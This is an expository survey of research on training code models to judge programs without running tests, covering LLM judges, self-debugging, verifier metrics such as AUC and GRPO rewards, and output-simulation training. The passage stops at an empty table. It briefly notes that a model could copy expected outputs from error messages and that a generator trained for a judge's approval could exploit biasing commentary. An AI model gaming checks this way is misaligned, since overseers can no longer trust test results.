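# Training code models to judge their own output without running tests, and how far this can replace execution feedback

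## How test execution is used and what it would mean to replace it

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a description in ordinary language. Its output can look exactly like a working program without being one. The usual way to check is to run the program on inputs whose correct outputs are already known. Developers rely on this check at nearly every stage. They use it to train code models and to grade the finished programs, and they let the models use it while working. The information a run returns, whether a test result, printed output or an error message, is called execution feedback.

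Running code takes time and infrastructure, though, and much real software has no usable tests. A second line of work therefore trains models to judge a program by reading it and reasoning about what it would do. The generator writes the code, and the verifier, which may be the same model or a separate one, judges whether the code is correct. A verdict is execution-free if the verifier reaches it without running the program, even if the verifier was trained on the results of a very large number of test runs.

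### One small program

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if there isn't one. Whoever set the task also wrote some tests. In its simplest form, a test is an input paired with the output a correct program must return. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of unit tests this way, and a program passes the set when it returns the right output for every input. Two of the tests are public, which means the model may see and use them while it works. In these tests, the list 3, 1, 2 must give 2, and the list 5, 5, 4 must give 4.

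The generator's first draft sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. For 3, 1, 2, it returns 2, which is correct. For 5, 5, 4, the sorted list is 4, 5, 5, so the program returns 5. The harness, which is the script that runs the tests, sends back a line such as "expected 4, got 5". The generator now has information it lacked when it wrote the draft. It can trace the wrong answer to the repeated 5, add a step that removes duplicates before sorting, and run the tests again. Both tests pass, and the generator submits the program.

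The grade depends on the hidden tests, which the task's author withholds until the final evaluation. One of them uses a list holding only the number 7, for which the right answer is None. The repaired program crashes because it looks for the second-to-last element in a list of one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) calls this kind of discrepancy the evaluation gap, defined as the probability of passing the visible tests minus the probability of passing the hidden ones. A program that passes the hidden tests may still be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that extra tests can expose more wrong programs, but passing them shows only that a program passes those particular tests.

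An execution-free verifier would have to judge the same draft from the task and the code alone. To reject the first version, it has to come up with a list with a repeated maximum, work out what sorting does to it, and recognize that the answer doesn't meet the "distinct" requirement. This is more work than reading "expected 4, got 5", and each step can go wrong. Most of the doubt about the approach concerns these steps. But the verifier isn't limited to the two inputs in the public tests. It could also check what the repaired program does with a list of length one, which no public test covers. The hope for the approach rests on this ability to consider untested inputs.

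The same loop applies to larger software. The task is typically a bug report about an existing code base (a repository), and the answer is a patch, a set of edits to its files. A coding agent is a model that can use tools over many steps. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard cycle, in which the agent inspects the code, proposes a patch, runs tests and revises the patch. The paper counts running a test framework or a script as execution, but not listing or searching files. This distinction is sensible because searching files doesn't run any of the repository's code.

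### Four places where execution enters

Verifiers are trained on programs labeled correct or incorrect. These labels usually come from running tests, in which case they are called execution labels. In *SWE-RM*, for example, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt repairs in real repositories, labeled each attempt by its test results, and trained a model to read an attempt and answer YES or NO. Once trained, the model judges attempts without running any code.

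Execution can also supply the reward for training a generator. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and learns to produce answers that earn higher rewards. For code, the obvious reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, but a verifier's score can be used instead.

Test results also serve as feedback during the task, like the "expected 4, got 5" in the example. The result is added to the text from which the model writes its next attempt, and the model's weights don't change.

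Finally, in evaluation, the hidden tests decide whether the submitted program counts as a solution. To keep evaluation separate from feedback, Jarmak adds the rule that a model should see details of a hidden test's failure while working only if the deployed system would have an equivalent source of information. Otherwise the experiment measures how well the model repairs code with help it won't have once deployed.

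The method that later work tries to match uses execution in three of these places at once. *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback; Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave language models competitive programming problems and up to three attempts at each. After each attempt, a harness ran the public tests and, if any failed, added the results to the conversation. Once the public tests passed or the attempts ran out, the harness also ran the hidden tests. The reward was 1 if every test passed and −1 if any failed, with a penalty of −0.2 for a response that contained no valid code. A further term kept the model close to its starting version. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns a running estimate of the expected reward and reinforces whatever beats it.

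Gehring and colleagues left some tests out of the feedback because the model could otherwise have copied the expected outputs from the error messages into its next program, and because running the full suite after each attempt would have been slow. RLEF has no verifier, and so no labels for one. Its reward, feedback and evaluation all come from running code.

Removing execution from one place leaves it in the others, because the runs happen at different times and serve different purposes. For example, if a verifier trained on execution labels supplies the reward for a generator, no tests run during the generator's training. But if the tests behind the labels never included a one-element list, the labels marked programs like the repaired one as correct, and the verifier learned to accept them. A company might instead forbid its coding agent to run tests after training. That removes the feedback,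 but the agent's skill may still come from training that used many test runs. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed execution from the reward and from the agent's working environment in training, but kept it for the verifier's labels and the main evaluation.

Evaluation nearly always still relies on execution, because showing that a model's verdict can replace a test result requires test results to compare the verdict with.

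### Why anyone wants a replacement

Running tests on a small function like the one above takes very little time or compute. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, contrast tasks by the resources needed to run their oracle, which is whatever decides pass or fail in testing. Some tasks, such as writing a function from a description, have an oracle that needs few resources, while others, such as resolving an issue in a repository, have one that needs many. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) similarly orders the checks used while an agent runs: a syntax check that takes almost no compute, then the public tests, then the full hidden suite, which takes the most.

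For repositories, most of the work comes before the first test runs. Each code base needs its own container with the right language version, the libraries the code depends on and a working test runner. Zeng and colleagues list the steps as building the container image, resolving the dependencies, identifying the relevant tests, and writing scripts that run them and parse the output. Automated pipelines for this still fail on many repositories. Lin and colleagues add that somebody has to maintain an image for every repository and release, and that running the tests adds waiting time and fills the model's context with logs.

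Execution feedback is often unavailable because private, commercial and old code bases frequently lack a reproducible environment or a decent set of tests. Even in competitive programming, where tests are customary, *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) describes self-contained programs with tests as scarce. Automatically generated tests only partly solve the problem, since they tend to miss cases, and for open-ended tasks it is hard to say what a test should assert.

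Existing tests can be too weak or too strict. Jarmak recounts an audit of SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real repository issues, that found 345 patches the original tests had wrongly passed. Shum and colleagues note that tests from real repositories are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue at hand. Sion and April found a hidden test in a standard benchmark that required particular behaviour for a negative argument, though the task description did not settle what should happen in that case, so a correct program could fail the test.

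Another complaint is that a pass-or-fail test result carries only one bit of information. An attempt that is one line away from correct gets the same zero as a hopeless one. A verifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 may be able to distinguish them.

Even so, a learned verdict is no better than a good test. Masud and colleagues regard execution as the most faithful reward when tests are available, because the check is deterministic and doesn't depend on any model, whereas a learned judge may drift as models change. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents (2026)* notes that execution-free methods can be less reliable and harder to interpret, and that they sometimes respond to style rather than function.

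### When the author is also the judge

In self-verification, the same model writes the code and judges it. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) describes one such training method, DuST. The model writes several candidate programs, a harness runs them to get execution labels, and the model then learns to rank the candidates. Learning to judge therefore changes the weights the model uses to write code, whereas training a separate verifier leaves the generator unchanged.

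The objection to self-verification is that a model can repeat its own misreading when it checks its code. Suppose it missed the word "distinct" in the task. It would write a program for the task as it read it, check the program against the same reading, and approve it. Sion and April describe this failure for code and tests that come from one reading of a specification, which can agree with each other and both be wrong. Execution doesn't depend on that reading, since the program returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 4 regardless of what the model predicts. Jarmak similarly requires an external observation to originate outside the inference that produced the candidate, which excludes a second model call that only rereads the same material.

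Execution does not provide independence by itself. Running the program shows what it returns, but the test's author had to know that 4 was the right answer. If the model that misread the task also writes the tests, it will write 5 as the expected output, and the incorrect program will pass. The test in the example catches the mistake because its author read the task correctly.

Whether a separate model helps depends on what it shares with the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-verification from verification by another model of the same family and by a model from a different family, and reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Its tasks were mathematics, logic and factual questions, not programming. Sion and April studied code and found that giving the verifier a fresh context, without the conversation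 of the model that wrote the code, helped more than switching to another company's model. However, their verifiers wrote and ran tests, and they compared only one pair of models, so switching may have helped less only because the second model was less capable. Neither study settles how much independence a judge that only reads code gains from being a different model.

### The measures

The basic measure of a generator is its pass rate, the share of problems for which its submitted program passes the hidden tests. For repository repairs, this is usually called the resolve rate. A verifier is harder to measure because the right measure depends on how the verifier is used. The two common uses, according to Venkatkrishna and colleagues, are choosing among finished programs and supplying the reward in training.

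Choosing usually means best-of-k. The generator writes k programs for one problem, and the system submits the one with the highest verifier score. Suppose k is 4 and the scores and test outcomes are these:

| Verifier's score | Test outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | pass |
| 0.8 | fail |
| 0.4 | pass |
| 0.2 | fail |

Best-of-4 submits the first program, which is correct. But if the scores are used as verdicts, with every program above 0.5 accepted, the verifier makes two errors. It accepts the second program, which is incorrect (a false acceptance), and rejects the third, which is correct (a false rejection). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 corrects the false rejection but not the false acceptance.

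AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the scores order the programs, without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a random correct program scores above a random incorrect one. In the table, the correct programs score 0.9 and 0.4 and the incorrect ones score 0.8 and 0.2, which gives four pairs to compare. The correct program scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.8, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. A verifier that scored at random would average 0.5.

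If the third score is lowered from 0.4 to 0.1, best-of-4 still submits the correct first program, but only two of the four pairs are in order and the AUC drops to 0.5. A verifier can therefore select a correct program every time and still rank the rest badly.

Error rates should also be reported with the generator's pass rate, because both affect how many accepted programs are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of incorrect programs and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 90 correct programs and 90 incorrect ones, so 50% of the accepted programs are correct. If 600 are correct, it accepts 540 correct programs and 40 incorrect ones, so about 93% are correct. Lu and colleagues define a verifier's gain as the percentage of accepted programs that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. The gain is 40 points in the first case and 33 in the second.

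Calibration error is the average distance between a verifier's stated confidence and the share of its verdicts that are right. Shum and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.9 on programs of which only 60% are correct, a distance of 0.3. If the same verifier also gives 0.7 to an equal number of programs, and 70% of those are correct, that distance is zero and the average is 0.15. AUC does not measure this distance. Halving every score in the table would change the stated confidences but not their order, so the AUC would stay the same.

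Scores matter in a different way once they become rewards. Many of the newer methods train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. PPO needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate the reward to expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the yardstick:

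$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$. The answer's advantage, $A_i$, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it. Two further terms limit how far the model can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference copy.

With test results as rewards, a group with one pass and three fails has an average of 0.25. The passing program gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is what the complaint about one bit means in practice. If the verifier's four original scores replace the test results, the advantages are roughly 1.14, 0.79, −0.61 and −1.31. Training then makes the second program more likely, though it fails its tests, and the third less likely, though it passes.

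## How well untrained models judge and repair code by reading it

A language model can judge whether a program does what its description says without execution labels or further training, so its accuracy is the baseline that a trained verifier has to improve on. These judgments are often wrong, and whether a model tends to accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones depends on the prompt and on where the code came from.

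### Rejecting correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge short Python functions from three benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain basic programming tasks, and QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects. Each of the roughly 700 tasks came with one correct program and one buggy one, which let Jin and Chen count both false rejections and false acceptances. The models read the task description and the code without running anything.

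Each model answered under three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation after the verdict. The full prompt asked for a verdict and then, if it was no, for an explanation and a corrected program. These are the error rates on HumanEval, in percent, with FA for false acceptance and FR for false rejection:

| Model | Direct: FA | Direct: FR | Explain: FA | Explain: FR | Full: FA | Full: FR |
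|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 8.5 | 25.6 | 7.3 | 23.2 | 5.5 | 34.1 |
| Claude-4.5-sonnet | 2.4 | 26.2 | 1.2 | 34.1 | 0.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 57.3 | 6.7 | 86.6 | 6.1 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 6.7 | 35.9 | 14.6 | 31.1 | 4.9 | 48.8 |

Under the direct prompt, the three commercial models accepted few buggy programs but rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. They did worse on MBPP, where GPT-4o rejected 36% of the correct programs and Claude-4.5-sonnet rejected 59%. False acceptance was a bigger problem on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs.

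The full prompt raised false rejection for all five models on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs under the direct prompt and 451 under the full one, or 88% of all the correct programs. Its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none, so measuring only those would make the full prompt look like an improvement.

The written explanations can't have made the models' verdicts worse, because the prompts required the verdict first and a language model writes its answer in order. The difference at that point was the instruction. The full prompt included instructions for what to do if the answer was no but none for yes, which suggests that there is a fault to find. Jin and Chen also describe the effect as a shift in the decision boundary, and they grant that the prompt may have changed the models' criteria rather than the quality of their reasoning.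 Adding only the request for an explanation had mixed effects. It more than doubled GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval and hardly changed Gemini's. Mistral's false rejections fell on all three benchmarks, but it accepted more of the buggy programs in HumanEval and MBPP.

An earlier paper by the same pair, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. One prompt had the model summarize what the task required, then what the code did, and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 48% to 15%. However, the experiment included only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored perfectly. The prompt also made Gemini-2.0-flash slightly worse on MBPP. The starting figure of 48% is hard to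 reconcile with the 26% in the table, which is for nominally the same model, benchmark and kind of prompt. These rates evidently depend on details of wording or model version that neither paper isolates.

The 2026 paper sorts 4,190 false rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48% of them the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input that would expose it. In 14% it added a requirement. For example, it might reject a correct program for finding the second-largest distinct number in a list because the program can't handle text, which the task never mentions. In 13% it claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" where the code needed "at most", and in 12% it misread the task description. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Most of the objections concerned what the program does, so running it could have settled many of them.

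A model may correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program under the full prompt, their explanations matched the symptom more than 90% of the time, but the symptoms were easy to match because they were broad categories such as incorrect output or a runtime error. The explanations matched the type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis may change the wrong part of the program.

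Jin and Chen found a way to undo most of the false rejections, but it requires running the code. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both the original and the fixed version on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The average false rejection rate on MBPP fell from 69% to 29%. However, the benchmark's tests also determined whether the original counted as correct, so the method doesn't help with code that has no tests.

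### Missing real mistakes

The low false acceptance rates in the table come from programs with deliberately inserted bugs. In practice, a verifier has to catch the mistakes a generator makes on its own, which seem to be harder to spot. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models write Java and Python functions for the CoderEval benchmark. The models then judged their own functions, one another's, and human-written reference solutions. The researchers scored these judgments against test results, which the models did not see.

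GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted 50% of the incorrect Java functions and 35% of the incorrect Python ones. It rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the test results was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures come from a prompt that had the model reason step by step before answering, so reasoning first was not enough to make its judgments reliable. The three other prompts gave similar agreement.

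Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each judge to find the causes. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as the absence of a null check that the description explicitly required. In 32%, it lacked the information that the solution had to use a particular element of the surrounding code. Another 27% were due to ambiguous descriptions, for which they do not blame the judge. The most common cause of false rejections was hallucination, at 33%, where the judge criticised statements that did not appear in the function or reported a requirement as missing when the code met it. In another 19%, the judge misinterpreted an actual statement in the code. These percentages pool all eight judges, several of which did little better than guessing, so they may not describe the best judge very well.

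The judges did no better when the analysis was repeated on functions that need nothing beyond the standard library, so missing context cannot explain most of their difficulty.

In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers used a tool to insert a bug into each of 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted. Both models rejected at least 88% of the altered functions, a far higher rate than GPT-4-turbo achieved on functions that models had written incorrectly. This may partly reflect a tendency to reject any unusual code. When the researchers rewrote the same correct functions without changing what they did, for instance by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones, although it had accepted all the originals.

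### Choosing between two answers

A judge that compares two programs doesn't need a threshold for acceptance, which removes one source of error. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs built from competitive programming problems. The code generation part pairs a program that passed all the tests with one that failed at least one. The other parts pair two repairs of a failed program, or two unit tests. Execution supplied the labels and, in the repair part, an error message for the judge to read, but the judge ran nothing. Each of the 26 judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

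Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better than the rest. On code generation, Gemini-2.5-Pro picked the correct program 82% of the time, compared with 58% for Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which does not reason at length. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, reached 71%, while Self-Taught-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was specially trained as a judge, reached 57%. This fits with the weak effect of step-by-step prompts on GPT-4-turbo, since prompting a model to reason doesn't teach it to check its own steps.

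On the pairs labeled hard, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy fell to 62% and most other judges fell below 50%. These low scores are partly a result of the labeling, because Jiang and colleagues set the difficulty of a pair by how many of the top judges got it right. More worryingly, accuracy changed by as much as 14 points when the two programs swapped places, even though their order has nothing to do with which one is correct.

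The judges compared programs in pairs because, when they scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. The reasoning model QwQ-32B, for example, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the incorrect one higher in 7%, and gave both the same score in 47%. When its scores differed, they favored the correct program 86% of the time. The problem with such a model's scores is mostly that they are coarse. That would still be a problem in GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of tied scores.

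These judges all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the pairs are short, self-contained problems. Zeng and colleagues' work on Dockerless examines frontier models on a harder task, judging patches to real repositories.

### Judging one's own code

Self-verification would be less reliable if models judged their own code more leniently than other models' code. To test for this, Crupi and colleagues subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share a judge accepted, so a positive result means the judge overrates the code. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.41 on its own Java functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 on those of the other seven models. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible, and the other judges showed no such preference.

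The measure has a weakness, however. If a share $p$ of the functions is correct, and the judge has a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$, the result is

$$b = a(1-p) - r\,p$$

so it changes with the quality of the code even when the judge's error rates stay the same. The paper reports that all the judges underrated code written by people, with −0.47 for GPT-4-turbo. But the human-written functions were the reference solutions, and the researchers had already dropped any that failed their tests. With $p = 1$ the formula reduces to $-r$, and no judge could have scored above zero. The figure does reveal that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of these functions, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall. Human authorship may not be the reason, since the reference solutions also cover the problems that were too difficult for the models to solve.

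CodeJudgeBench allows a cleaner comparison, because every pair contains one correct and one incorrect program by the same author. For three of the models that both wrote code and served as judges, the paper breaks the results down by author. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows when they saw the author's whole response:

| Judge | Gemini-2.5-Pro's code | Gemini-2.5-Flash's code | Claude-3.7-Sonnet's code |
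|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.9 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.8 | 70.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 63.5 | 66.3 | 73.4 |
| Average of 12 judges | 65.4 | 69.4 | 79.5 |

Eleven of the 12 judges found Gemini-2.5-Pro's code harder to judge than Claude-3.7-Sonnet's, presumably because a stronger programmer makes subtler mistakes. So although Gemini-2.5-Pro was 21 points worse on its own code than on Claude's, that doesn't by itself show a blind spot. A fairer test is to compare each judge with the average judge on the same model's code. Gemini-2.5-Pro beat that average by 11 to 12 points on the other two models' code but by only 4.5 on its own. Gemini-2.5-Flash also had its smallest lead on its own code, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which was below average everywhere, was furthest below on its own. All three results suggest that models are worse at judging their own code, but the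 evidence is thin. There were only three models, with a few hundred pairs for each, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's lead on its own code was only about a point smaller than its lead on one of the other models' code.

The judges also did slightly better when given the author's commentary along with the code, and slightly worse when Jiang and colleagues removed the comments. The commentary may help a judge follow the program, but it may also bias the judge toward approving the code, which would matter a great deal once a generator is trained to get the judge's approval.

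### Explaining a program in order to repair it

Self-Debugging, a 2023 method by Chen and colleagues, was an early attempt to use a model's judgment of its own code to improve that code without running tests. It was inspired by "rubber duck debugging", in which a programmer finds mistakes by explaining code line by line to a rubber duck. The method works without changing the model's weights. A few worked examples in the prompt show the model how to explain its code, compare the explanation with the task, decide whether the code is right, and rewrite it if not.

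The experiment without unit tests used Spider, a benchmark in which the model translates questions about a database into SQL queries. In one example from the paper, the task is to find customers who have both an order "On Road" and an order "Shipped". The first query selected orders with either status. The explanation of this query contained "or" where the question had "both", and the model detected the mismatch. The second query required a single order to have both statuses, which is impossible, so it returned an empty table. The third query found the customers with each status separately and kept those on both lists.

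Self-Debugging improved accuracy on Spider by 2 to 3%, and by 9% on the hardest questions. This was not repair by reading alone, because the system ran each query and put the first rows of the resulting table into the prompt. When it started from several candidate queries, it also ran them and chose the most frequent result. The model had no known correct answer to compare with. On tasks with unit tests, where it could see such answers, the improvement reached 12%.

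### What the failing program adds

Repair methods usually show the model its failed program, the test results and an instruction to try again, all at once. If the next program works, any of these may be the reason, or the model may have succeeded by chance on another try. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated these explanations with a placebo-controlled design borrowed from drug trials.

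The experiment used three small code models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with their weights frozen. It took 290 combinations of a model and a task from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, all of them cases in which eight earlier attempts had failed the public tests. In each condition the model got four new attempts, and a case counted as solved if any of them passed both the public and the hidden tests. The conditions differed in what the prompt contained besides the task:

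| Added to the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failing program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| Instruction to correct the solution, without the program | 23 |
| Failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failing program and generic advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Failing program alone | 8 |

Every prompt that contained the failing program also contained the instruction "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." So even the bottom row depends on execution. A test run had shown that the program was wrong, and the system showed the model whichever earlier program had passed the most public tests. The model had to find the fault by reading the code.

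The model did better without seeing the failing program. Blind resampling solved 25 cases that showing the program alone did not, while the reverse was true of only 7. Adding the instruction without the program made no detectable difference, so the instruction did not cause the gap. The cause could be the program itself or the length of the prompt, which roughly tripled, and the experiment cannot separate the two. İşcan suggests anchoring, meaning that the model stays close to the wrong solution it is shown, but the study did not measure this.

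Adding up to six failed tests, written out as inputs and outputs, brought the total back to 26. With a placebo that kept the program, instruction and layout but replaced the tests with the same number of general remarks about requirements, the total was only 11. In this sample, the improvement therefore came from the content of the tests rather than from the extra text. Even so, the feedback only offset the harm from showing the program. The top two conditions each solved 20 cases that the other missed. They may complement each other, but two separate rounds of blind resampling could also solve different cases.

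The evidence that the test content helps is weaker than the evidence that the bare program does harm. In a second sample of 60 cases, the placebo did better than the real tests, by 3 cases to 1. A later trial used 69 cases in which the best earlier program had already passed at least a third of the public tests, where feedback should help most. The real tests beat the placebo by one case, and feeding back what the program had done when it ran gave the same margin. These samples are too small to show that the content is worthless, but they don't support a confident claim that it helps.

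How far these results apply to larger models is uncertain. A model with a billion parameters may be unable to use a failed test that a stronger model could readily use, and İşcan warns that the harm from the bare program may shrink or vanish with size. The study also used tasks that the models had already failed eight times. Gehring and colleagues got larger models to use execution feedback, but only by training them to. The study's baseline does apply to larger models, because a repair method that improves on the first draft has shown little unless it also beats the same number of fresh attempts.

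### When the model writes its own tests

If nobody has supplied tests, the model could still get execution feedback by writing and running its own. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the same description, ran the program on the tests, and revised the program if any test failed.

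Repair worked when the feedback came from the benchmark's tests. After two rounds with full details of the failures, GPT-4o rose from 76.5% to 83.1% on the extended version of MBPP. When it used tests it had written itself, it ended where it began, at 76.5%. With self-written tests on the extended HumanEval, GPT-4o dropped from 87.8% to 85.4% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet from 89.0% to 79.3%.

The problem was in the tests GPT-4o wrote. On HumanEval, 98% of the test inputs were valid, but only 90% of the expected outputs were correct, and only 59% of the test suites were free of errors. If the errors fell at random, about 35% of suites with ten tests would be free of them (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on certain problems, as one would expect if a model that misreads a task gets several of its tests wrong for the same reason.

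A failed test means that either the program or the test is wrong, and the model has to work out which. Take the task of finding the second-largest distinct number again. Suppose the program is correct and returns 4 for the list 5, 5, 4, but the model's test expects 5. The harness reports "expected 5, got 4". If the model changes the program to match the test, it will remove the step that drops duplicates and break a correct program. To avoid this, it would have to work out the right answer from the task description, which is the same judgment it got wrong when it wrote the test.

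Such false alarms are most common on problems the model usually solves. GPT-4o's first attempt passes the original tests on about 92 of every 100 HumanEval problems. If faulty suites were spread evenly over the problems, 41% of those 92 correct programs, or about 38, would fail a faulty test, while at most 8 programs would fail because they were wrong. The paper reports the same imbalance for HumanEval and MBPP. On the harder competitive problems of LiveCodeBench, more of the first drafts were wrong, so more of the alarms were real. GPT-4o gained about three points there when it was told only that its program had failed. It gained less when it was also given the details, because a wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target.

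Chen and colleagues then withheld the expected outputs and the pass-or-fail result. They gave the model only the values of the program's variables at each stage of a run, and it had to judge whether those values made sense. GPT-4o's score rose from 76.5% to 79.1% on the extended MBPP and from 46.0% to 47.6% on LiveCodeBench. The gains were small, and some models scored lower on some benchmarks, but the large drops disappeared. The model still relied on execution to show what the program did, and judged by reading whether that was what the task required. Without the run, a model would have to predict the values itself, and untrained models that try to repair their programs this way do not succeed.

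## Training a model to predict what its own code will output

A model that can predict what a program prints can check the program against the public tests without running it. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this for programs the models had written. This task is narrower than the judgments that Jin and Chen or Crupi and colleagues asked for, because each public test comes with its expected output. The model only needs to predict the program's actual output and compare the two.

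### Simulating a program by hand

Take the task of finding the second-largest distinct number in a list again. This attempt keeps the largest number so far in `top` and the next largest in `runner`:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    top = None
    runner = None
    for x in nums:
        if top is None or x > top:
            runner = top
            top = x
        elif runner is None or x > runner:
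            runner = x
    return runner
```

To simulate it on the list 5, 5, 4, a reader goes through the loop once per number and writes down both variables each time:

| x | Which branch runs | top | runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | | None | None |
| 5 | the first, because top is None | 5 | None |
| 5 | the second, because runner is None | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | neither | 5 | 5 |

The program returns 5, but the public test expects 4, so the simulation predicts a failure. For the input 3, 1, 2, the same procedure gives 2, which is correct.

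The prediction for 5, 5, 4 depends on the third row. The code doesn't skip the second 5, although a reader who knows the task may expect it to skip a repeated value. A simulator has to follow the code as written rather than the purpose it infers from the function's name.

### Learning from recorded runs

Language models learn programming mostly from source code, which rarely shows the values its variables take. In *CWM*, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) added those values to the training data. They ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line, much as in the table above. Their 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model (CWM), learned to predict which line would run next and the variable values that would result. The recordings leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as writing a file.

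Maimon and colleagues, who also work at Meta's FAIR laboratory, turned such recordings into prose. They collected about 30 million functions from public repositories and 35,000 solutions to competitive programming problems. They ran these on suitable inputs and gave each recording to the model Qwen3-32B, which explained the run step by step and stated the final output. They discarded explanations with the wrong output, which left about 80 million. CWM's training data included similar explanations but relied mainly on the structured format. Prose is closer to the reasoning that models already write, and it can cover the remaining rounds of a repetitive loop in one sentence.

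The filter checks only the final output, so explanations with mistakes in the intermediate steps can pass. One published sample explains a program that finds the largest sum of neighboring numbers in the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The explanation describes a running value as "incrementally adding 1", although the value stays at 1 throughout. The sample passed the filter because its final answer, 1, is correct.

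Training on these explanations still improved output prediction. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model predicted 75.5% of outputs correctly, compared with 48.5% after the same amount of training without the explanations. The 3-billion-parameter version rose from 37.5% to 68.0%.

But neither model got better at writing programs. The larger one scored 63.2% on MBPP with the explanations and 63.4% without them. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, point to a similar result for a small version of CWM. Adding the recorded runs raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real repository issues it resolved went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Better predictions apparently don't improve a coding system's results unless the system uses them.

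### Rewarding correct predictions

Maimon and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The model received a program and an input, reasoned about the run, and predicted what the program would print. The reward was +1 if the prediction matched the real output, allowing for small rounding differences, and −1 if it didn't.

Each of the roughly 143,000 training examples paired a public test input with a program that CWM or Qwen2.5-7B had written for a competitive programming problem. For each problem, the researchers kept at most four correct programs per model, since correct programs all print the same output for a given input. Incorrect programs are a better test of simulation, because a model can't predict their output by solving the problem.

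With this stage, CWM correctly predicted about 89% of the outputs of competitive programs, compared with between 30% and 38% for a version that had learned from the explanations without it.

Self-verification requires the model to do this for its own code. Maimon and colleagues tested this on two sets of problems, DMC (282 problems from CodeContests) and LCB-IO (287 from LiveCodeBench). The percentages of outputs predicted correctly were:

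| Model | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|
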